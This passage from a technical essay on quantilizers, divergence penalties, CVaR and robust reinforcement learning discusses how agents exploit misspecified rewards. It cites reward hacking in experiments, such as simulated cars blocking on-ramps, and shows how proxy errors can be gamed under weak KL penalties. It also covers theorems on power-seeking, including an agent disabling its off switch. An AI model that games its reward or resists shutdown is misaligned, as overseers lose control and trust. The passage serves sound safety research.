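A bound on each choice does not give the same bound on a series of choices. Suppose a program sets two heating dials between 0 and 1, the base distribution is uniform, and the estimated utility is the sum of the settings. With q = 1/8 for each dial separately, the program always sets both above 0.875. With q = 1/8 for the pair, it picks at random among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. If the boiler fails when both dials are above 0.875, the probability of failure is 1/64 under the base distribution and at most 1/8 when the program chooses the dials as a pair. When it chooses them separately, the boiler always fails, which is 64 times as often as under the base distribution.

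If the agent quantilizes T choices separately, the cap on the whole series is (1/q)^T, as with nested CVaR. It could instead apply a single cap to the whole series, but then ten choices share a factor of 20, as they did under the adversary's budget for a path, and the agent can hardly improve any one of them. The single cap is needed only if combinations of choices can cause harm. If the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each dial, capping each dial at 1/q keeps the expected total within 1/q times its value under the base distribution.

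When earlier actions determine which states arise later, the agent may reach bad states more often than the base does, so adding up costs is not enough. The agent can instead cap the ratio between how often it visits each state and how often the base does. This bounds any hidden cost that adds up over the states visited. If there are finitely many states, finding the best policy under the cap is a linear program.

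Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), avoid the problem by letting the agent make one lasting choice. The agent's reward sensor gives false readings in some states. The agent explores until it has seen every state, then picks one at random from those with a reading above a threshold and stays there. If 100 of 1,000 states read above the threshold and two of those readings are false, the agent settles in a state with a false reading 2% of the time. A maximizer would settle in such a state whenever a false reading was the highest.

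### Agents that keep their options open

MIRI's summary also lists the hope that quantilizers will avoid seizing resources. A maximizer might try to seize them whatever its goal, because many different goals are easier to reach with more resources. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if the base rarely does. A standard objection to agents that look only for a good enough result is that they might build a maximizer to do their work. A quantilizer is also unlikely to do this if the base rarely does.

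A theorem on power-seeking bears on this hope. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If an assignment of utilities makes death the best ending, swapping death's utility with that of either fruit makes survival best. Since there are two such swaps, the maximizer survives in most assignments. The argument works for any decision rule that people can redirect by swapping utilities in this way, which Turner and Tadepalli call retargetable. They interpret survival as a simple case of seeking power, because a living player has more options.

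A quantilizer with a uniform base is retargetable, because it treats all outcomes alike except for their utilities. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers this case. This is consistent with Taylor's bound. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outcomes are available only if the agent prevents people from switching it off. A uniform base already gives these outcomes a total probability of 0.9. The bound is 20 times 0.9, which is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit how likely the quantilizer is to choose one of them.

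A base drawn from human behaviour might give plans that disable the off switch a total probability of 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would then pick one at most 0.001/0.05 = 2% of the time, whatever its utilities. The swapping argument fails here because exchanging the utilities of an ordinary plan and a plan that disables the switch does not exchange their base probabilities. This protection depends on the plans being rare in the base, so it does not extend to ways of gaining power that people use every day.

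### A chi-square limit on where the agent goes

Training methods for AI systems usually limit departures from a base policy with a divergence instead of a cap on likelihood ratios. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known case, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train a language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want.

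Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a chi-square penalty on the states and actions that the agent visits. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r > 0 under the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for small chi-square balls, no policy can raise the average of the remainder above the square root of its chi-square divergence from the base. Therefore

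gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × chi-square) )

With r = 0.8 and a chi-square divergence of 1, a policy that gains 0.9 on the proxy gains at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 in true reward. By the same argument, the proxy gain is at most the square root of the divergence, here 1, so the guarantee is positive only if the policy achieves more than 60% of that maximum. Unlike Taylor's bound, this one allows the proxy to be too low as well as too high, but it requires a value for r, which depends on a true reward that nobody can measure directly.

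Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy favoured low spending on insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

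| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy only, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-square on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
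| Chi-square on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

The choice between penalizing differences in actions and penalizing differences in visits mattered most for glucose. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This resembles the problem with separate caps for each choice, where small departures multiply. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same. There, the advantage of chi-square over KL (16.94 against 16.81) is small compared with the variation between runs.

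These figures make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because the researchers report each one at the strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer relying on a proxy could not measure. However, they found that penalties on visits worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.

### KL and heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty restrains extreme likelihood ratios much less than a chi-square penalty, because it averages their logarithms. If the agent makes an answer a million times as likely as under the base, the answer counts as 999,999 in the chi-square average but only as 13.8 in the KL average. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show what can go wrong with a KL penalty. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly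 than any decaying exponential.

Suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so its mean is 1.5. An agent raises the probability of an error above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. Such errors average 1.5 million, so this adds 15 to the expected proxy reward and nothing to the true utility, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. By choosing even rarer errors, the agent can raise the proxy reward without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards 0. The worst-case mean of the lognormal cost in the earlier example was infinite over any KL ball for the same reason, although the adversary in that example was imaginary.

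A cap of 20 on the likelihood ratio prevents this, because the expected error is then at most the error's CVaR at 0.05, which is about 4.1. A limit of 19 on the chi-square divergence keeps the expected error below 5.3 and rules out the agent's trick, which has a divergence of about 10⁸.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models. Each text can be generated in only one way, word by word, so a penalty on the model's word choices amounts to a penalty on whole texts. If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty instead raises the true utility without limit. They add that training may not find the harmful policies even if they exist, and that a bounded reward rules them out.

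They also study a quantilizer that picks at random among the base policy's actions with a proxy reward above some threshold, so its q falls as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavier tail than the true utility and is independent of it, the average true utility of the selected actions falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because almost every extremely high score comes from a large error. So a quantilizer with a very small q can lose its advantage over the base policy even when its selection does no harm.

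To see which case holds in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One scored 16,000 texts from a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the chatbot that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot and raise average reward by less than 0.03. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is log(1/q), so with the same divergence it could sample from about the top 1/600,000 of the chatbot's answers.

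## A wrong reward function: what a tail objective on returns does not cover

Averaging the worst outcomes does not protect against a wrong reward function. In the formula ρ(X) = max E_Q[X], the adversary chooses the distribution Q but has to use the cost X that the planner wrote down. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so if it leaves out something that matters, X leaves it out too, whichever Q the adversary chooses. A quantilizer does limit the harm from a wrong utility estimate, because it stays close to behaviour that people trust.

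### Two plans with the same expected cost

Suppose the warehouse owner has to get rid of some waste. Plan A is to pay a contractor a fixed fee of 1. He will dump the waste in a river, and she will have to pay 99 for the clean-up. Her model leaves this out, so the true cost is 100. Plan B is to use her own truck, which costs 0 or 2 with equal chance, and her model of this plan is correct.

In the model, both plans have an expected cost of 1, so a risk-neutral owner is indifferent. The CVaR of plan A is 1 at every tail fraction α, because its modeled cost is constant. The CVaR of plan B is 2 if α is at most ½, and 1/α if α is between ½ and 1. An owner who minimizes CVaR at any α below 1 therefore chooses plan A and pays 100.

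Changing the risk measure doesn't help. Every coherent measure assigns a risk of 1 to a cost that is certain to be 1, and every coherent measure whose envelope contains P assigns plan B a risk of at least 1. Greater caution therefore only makes plan A look better by comparison. Plan A costs 1 under every distribution on the model's outcomes, so putting them all in the ambiguity set doesn't change its risk. A Wasserstein ball of radius 99, with the difference in cost as the distance, does include a cost of 100 for plan A, but it also raises plan B's worst-case expected cost to 100, so the owner is indifferent again.

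### Cost errors that a tail average does cover

Some cost errors have the same effect as a change in probabilities. Suppose the modelled cost X is never negative and the true cost in each outcome is r times as large, where the factor r can differ between outcomes. If r never exceeds 1/α and averages at most 1 under P, then

E_P[rX] ≤ CVaR_α(X)

This holds because we can raise r in outcomes where it is below the cap until it averages exactly 1. Doing so cannot lower the left side, and it makes r a likelihood ratio in CVaR's envelope.

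For example, suppose a collapse really costs 2,000 instead of 100. The factor is 20 for a collapse and 1 for a damaged roof. An undamaged year costs nothing, so we can set its factor to 0. The average factor is 0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.29, so the condition holds at α = 0.05. The true expected cost is 20.9, below the CVaR of 28.

CVaR can thus cover a large understatement of the cost of a rare event. It cannot cover the mistake about plan A, where the factor is 100 in every outcome and so averages 100. To treat that mistake as an error in probabilities, the owner would need a model that gives positive probability to an outcome in which plan A costs 100. She can instead use a different duality, in which the adversary changes the costs.

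### An adversary who changes the costs

The second duality follows from the formula for the entropic measure. For a fixed cost X, the largest value of E_Q[X] − λ KL(Q, P) over all Q is λ log E_P[e^(X/λ)]. So for every Q and every X,

E_Q[X] ≤ λ KL(Q, P) + λ log E_P[e^(X/λ)]

In the entropic measure, the planner fixes X and the adversary chooses Q. Now let the planner choose the distribution and the adversary choose the cost. Let γ be a reference policy, such as the owner's former manager's habits, and let π be the planner's own policy. Write c(a) for the modelled cost of action a and d(a) for the error, so that the true cost is c(a) + d(a). Replacing Q by π, P by γ and X by d gives

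E_π[d] ≤ λ KL(π, γ) + λ log E_γ[e^(d/λ)]

Suppose the adversary may use only errors with E_γ[e^(d/λ)] ≤ 1. The last term is then at most 0, so he can raise the expected cost by at most λ KL(π, γ). He reaches this limit with

d(a) = λ log( π(a) / γ(a) )

because the average of π(a)/γ(a) under γ is 1. Therefore

E_π[c] + λ KL(π, γ) = max over allowed d of E_π[c + d]

A planner who adds a KL penalty to her expected cost plans for the worst reward function in a particular set. If the true reward function is in that set, her true expected cost is at most her penalized cost.

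The best policy for her is π(a) proportional to γ(a)e^(−c(a)/λ). Under the worst errors for this policy, c(a) + d(a) is the same for every action, so she has no reason to change her probabilities. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proved this indifference for single decisions and identified it as a property of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. In that paper, E_γ[e^(d/λ)] is subtracted from the adversary's objective as a penalty instead of being limited. This adds λ log λ to his best errors for every action, so it does not affect the policy.

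Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive the set of allowed errors for sequential problems and for a wider family of divergences. With a KL penalty on actions, the limit on d applies in each state separately, so an adversary who reduces the reward for one action must increase the reward for another in the same state. In their example, an agent on a grid earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the worst-case adversary reduces the reward for moving towards it and increases the reward for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty makes the policy robust to larger changes but also lowers the value the theorem guarantees.

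### Errors outside the matching set

The set excludes some plausible errors. Since the exponential function is convex, E_γ[e^(d/λ)] ≤ 1 implies that d averages at most 0 under γ. The adversary can make some actions worse than modelled but cannot make the reference policy worse on average. The error in the waste example is 99 for plan A and 0 for plan B. If the reference policy ever uses plan A, this error is outside the set for every λ.

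The penalty can still help if the reference rarely uses plan A. Suppose the former manager hired the contractor for one load in a thousand. Because the modelled costs are equal, the penalized planner copies him, and her true expected cost is about 1.1 instead of 100. The general inequality gives a bound of 1.17 at λ = 100 if the last term is kept.

Suppose the contractor's modelled fee is 0, but the true cost of plan A is still 100. At λ = 1, the planner hires him with probability 0.0027, and her true expected cost is about 1.3. At λ = 0.1, she hires him with probability 0.96, and her true expected cost is about 95.7. The worst adversary raises the cost of plan A by at most 1 in both cases. Her cost is low at λ = 1 because the manager rarely hired the contractor and the penalty is strong, even though her ambiguity set does not contain an error of 100.

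Other penalties correspond to other sets of errors. The table gives the largest amount by which errors of each kind can raise the expected cost of a policy π.

| Limit on the error d | Largest rise in expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never negative, average at most k under γ | k × largest ratio π(a)/γ(a) |
| Average 0 and variance at most v under γ | √(v × chi-square divergence of π from γ) |
| E_γ[e^(d/λ)] at most 1 | λ × KL divergence of π from γ |
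| Sum of squares at most r² | r × √(sum of π(a)²) |

The first row is the quantilizer's bound on hidden costs. Each of the first three rows assumes something about how wrong the costs are for the reference policy. The last row has no reference policy. It comes from *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021), which shows that for any set of reward errors, planning for the worst one is equivalent to adding a penalty that depends on the policy.

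With r = 99, the set in the last row contains the true error of the waste example. Always choosing plan A or plan B has a worst case of 1 + 99 = 100. Choosing by coin toss has a worst case of 1 + 99 × 0.71, or about 71, so the planner tosses a coin, and her true expected cost is 50.5. She does not choose plan B because the set allows equally large errors for both plans. If she instead allows an error of 99 for plan A and none for plan B, the worst cases are 100 and 1, and she chooses plan B. As with the two leak sensors, she has to specify which part of the model she doubts.

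Grand-Clément points out that a randomized policy leaves part of the decision to a random-number generator, which may be hard to explain to people in fields such as healthcare.

### What maximum-entropy training guarantees

Many reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. With n possible actions, the entropy of π is log n minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy. The bonus therefore leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, but the objective's value differs by λ log n.

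Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the objective with an entropy bonus equals the worst-case expected reward over a set of reward functions. Brekelmans and colleagues object that the original reward function is not in the set as Eysenbach and Levine describe it. Without the reference, the limit on the errors becomes

Σ e^(d(a)/λ) ≤ 1

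With two or more actions, d = 0 violates this limit, and every allowed error lowers costs. At λ = 1 with two actions, an error that is equal for both must lower each cost by at least 0.69. The guarantee therefore covers only tasks easier than the one in the model. Raising λ increases the required reduction, which explains why Eysenbach and Levine found that a stronger bonus might make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues keep the uniform reference in the formula, so the original reward function is in the set and a larger λ gives a larger set.

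For a KL penalty, Derman and colleagues let the adversary raise the cost of each action by at most λ log(π(a)/γ(a)), independently of the other actions. Such errors d always satisfy E_γ[e^(d/λ)] ≤ 1, so this set lies inside the one that Brekelmans and colleagues found. Both sets give the same worst case, but only the smaller one depends on the policy, so a planner can use the larger set to compare policies against the same possible errors.

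*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves a converse. For any collection of reward functions, there is a single reward function for which training with an entropy bonus gives a policy with the best worst case over the collection. The proof takes a policy π* with the best worst case and uses log π*(a) as the reward. The objective then equals minus the KL divergence from π*, so it is maximized when the policy equals π*. Constructing this reward requires π*, so the theorem does not make the worst-case problem easier to solve.

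Protection against reward errors does not extend to errors in how the environment responds to actions. Eysenbach and Levine trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way without changing the reward function. The policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while one trained without the bonus almost always hit it. Their theorem for changes to the environment requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward function. Derman and colleagues similarly find that errors in transition probabilities call for a penalty that also depends on the value of later states.

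Penalties are much faster to compute than explicit worst cases. Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy on a grid of 25 cells with errors in both rewards and transitions. The evaluation took 0.02 seconds with a penalty and 54.8 seconds when they solved a worst-case problem at every step.

Errors in different states may also share a cause. If a reward function ignores pollution, it is wrong wherever the agent can pollute. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) reports a result by Gadot and colleagues that, when the reward errors in different states are linked and the environment is known, the penalty applies to how often the policy visits each state. This agrees with experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which penalties on visits worked better than penalties on actions.

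### A belief about the cost function

The owner can instead include the doubt in the model, as she did when she gave the engineer's Q a prior probability. If she assigns probability p to plan A costing 100, CVaR can then raise p.

| Belief p that plan A costs 100 | Mean cost of plan A | CVaR of plan A at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 1.05 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 20.8 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 100 |

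Plan B has a mean of 1 and a CVaR of 2. With a belief of 5%, the worst 5% of cases are exactly those in which plan A costs 100, so an owner who minimizes CVaR chooses plan B. With a belief of 0, nothing changes at any tail fraction, as with any other outcome that has zero probability in the model.

In the second row, the risk-neutral owner prefers plan B, but the owner who minimizes CVaR prefers plan A because her dislike of the spread in plan B outweighs her slight doubt about plan A. To protect herself only against a wrong cost function, she can first average over luck and then apply CVaR to her belief about the cost function. Plan B then has a cost of 1 under either cost function, and plan A is worse for every positive p. In the terms of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, her doubt about the cost function is epistemic uncertainty and the luck in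 plan B is aleatoric uncertainty.

Imitation learning, in which an agent learns from human examples, is one way to form a belief about the cost function. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) presents BROIL, which combines the expected return and the CVaR of the return under an unknown reward function, with weights the user chooses. The paper reports better overall performance than both a method that plans for the worst reward function and one that ignores risk. If the owner in the waste example gives equal weight to the mean and CVaR at 0.05, then with p = 0.0005 plan A scores 1.52 and plan B scores 1.5, so she chooses plan B.

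BROIL needs a probability distribution over reward functions. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), this distribution can come from human demonstrations, people's preferences between demonstrations, or a reward function that a designer wrote. In the last case, known as inverse reward design, the learner uses the written reward function as evidence about the intended one.

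Suppose the owner starts with p = 0.05 and watches a neighbour who knows the true costs. If the plans cost the same, he chooses either with probability one half, and if plan A costs 100 he always chooses plan B. After he has chosen plan B five times, her belief rises to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (1/2)⁵) ≈ 0.63

If the neighbour chooses plan A even once, her belief falls to 0. That is correct if he knows about the river. If he does not, his choice is no evidence about the clean-up bill, but the calculation still removes the true cost function from her belief, and no later choice of α restores it.

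Learning the distribution from demonstrations also takes a lot of computation. According to the 2020 paper, it typically requires solving a complete planning problem many times, which makes it difficult for complex control tasks.

### Training on many simulators

Robotics researchers have used a tail average over beliefs to deal with inaccurate simulators. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) starts from a probability distribution over physical parameters such as mass and friction. In each round of training, the algorithm draws a set of simulators from this distribution, runs the current policy once in each, and improves the policy using only the worst fraction ε of the runs. When ε is small, the first few rounds use all the runs, because learning is otherwise unstable. After testing the policy on the target system, the researchers use the data to update the distribution.

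They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Policies trained with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with ε = 0.1 on masses from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5 performed well at every mass they tested, with almost no loss. That comparison does not separate the benefit of varying the mass from the benefit of the tail average. In another test that varied several physical parameters, the policy trained on the tail average worked for a wider range of robots.

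The formula and the algorithm in the paper treat luck differently. The formula ranks simulators by their average return and then averages over the worst ones. The algorithm ranks single runs, so an unlucky run in an accurate simulator can also count. To see the difference, suppose the warehouse owner gives probability 0.1 to the engineer's Q and 0.9 to P. At a tail fraction of 0.1, the worst model is Q, and its mean cost is 11.8. If she ranks single years instead, a collapse has probability 0.019 and a damaged roof 0.099, and her CVaR is

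(0.019 × 100 + 0.081 × 10) / 0.1 = 27.1

The lower figure suits an owner of many warehouses with independent damage, because her luck averages out.

Rajeswaran and colleagues say the simulators should ideally include the true system but will in practice miss some effects. They report that their policies also coped with changes in physical properties that did not vary across the simulators. A policy that can handle many masses may well handle some changes in friction too.

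A wrong reward function is harder to detect than a wrong model of the physics. When a real robot is heavier than expected, its movements reveal the mistake, and the algorithm can update its belief. But an agent that computes its own reward with a wrong function gets the same wrong number each time it repeats an action. In the waste example, the owner could pay the contractor's fee a hundred times and not learn about the river until somebody billed her for it.

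### Several reward models

Developers who train a reward model from human judgements can represent their uncertainty about the true reward by training several models, each from different random starting values or on a different part of the data. They can treat this ensemble as a rough belief about the true reward. The agent can then maximize the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or a tail average, which is the mean of its lowest scores.

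Suppose five equally weighted reward models estimate the cost of plan A. If four estimate 1 and one estimates 100, the ensemble assigns probability 0.2 to a cost of 100, and the CVaR of plan A at 0.05 is 100. If all five estimate 1, the CVaR and the highest estimate are both 1. If each model had an independent 30% chance of detecting the true cost, all five would miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they all learned from the same people, and none of those people knew about the river, all five would miss the true cost every time.

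The same limit applies when scores are continuous. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 equally good answers, and each reward model's score is the true value plus two independent, normally distributed errors. One error has standard deviation 1 and differs between models, and the other has standard deviation 0.5 and is the same for all of them. The agent picks the answer with the highest average score across the models.

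| Reward models in the ensemble | Average amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds its true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.6 |

Averaging five models removes about 40% of the overestimate, but averaging any number of them removes at most 55%, because it does not reduce the error they share. Taking the lowest score instead of the average makes the agent avoid answers on which the models disagree, but the models may agree on an answer that they all overrate.
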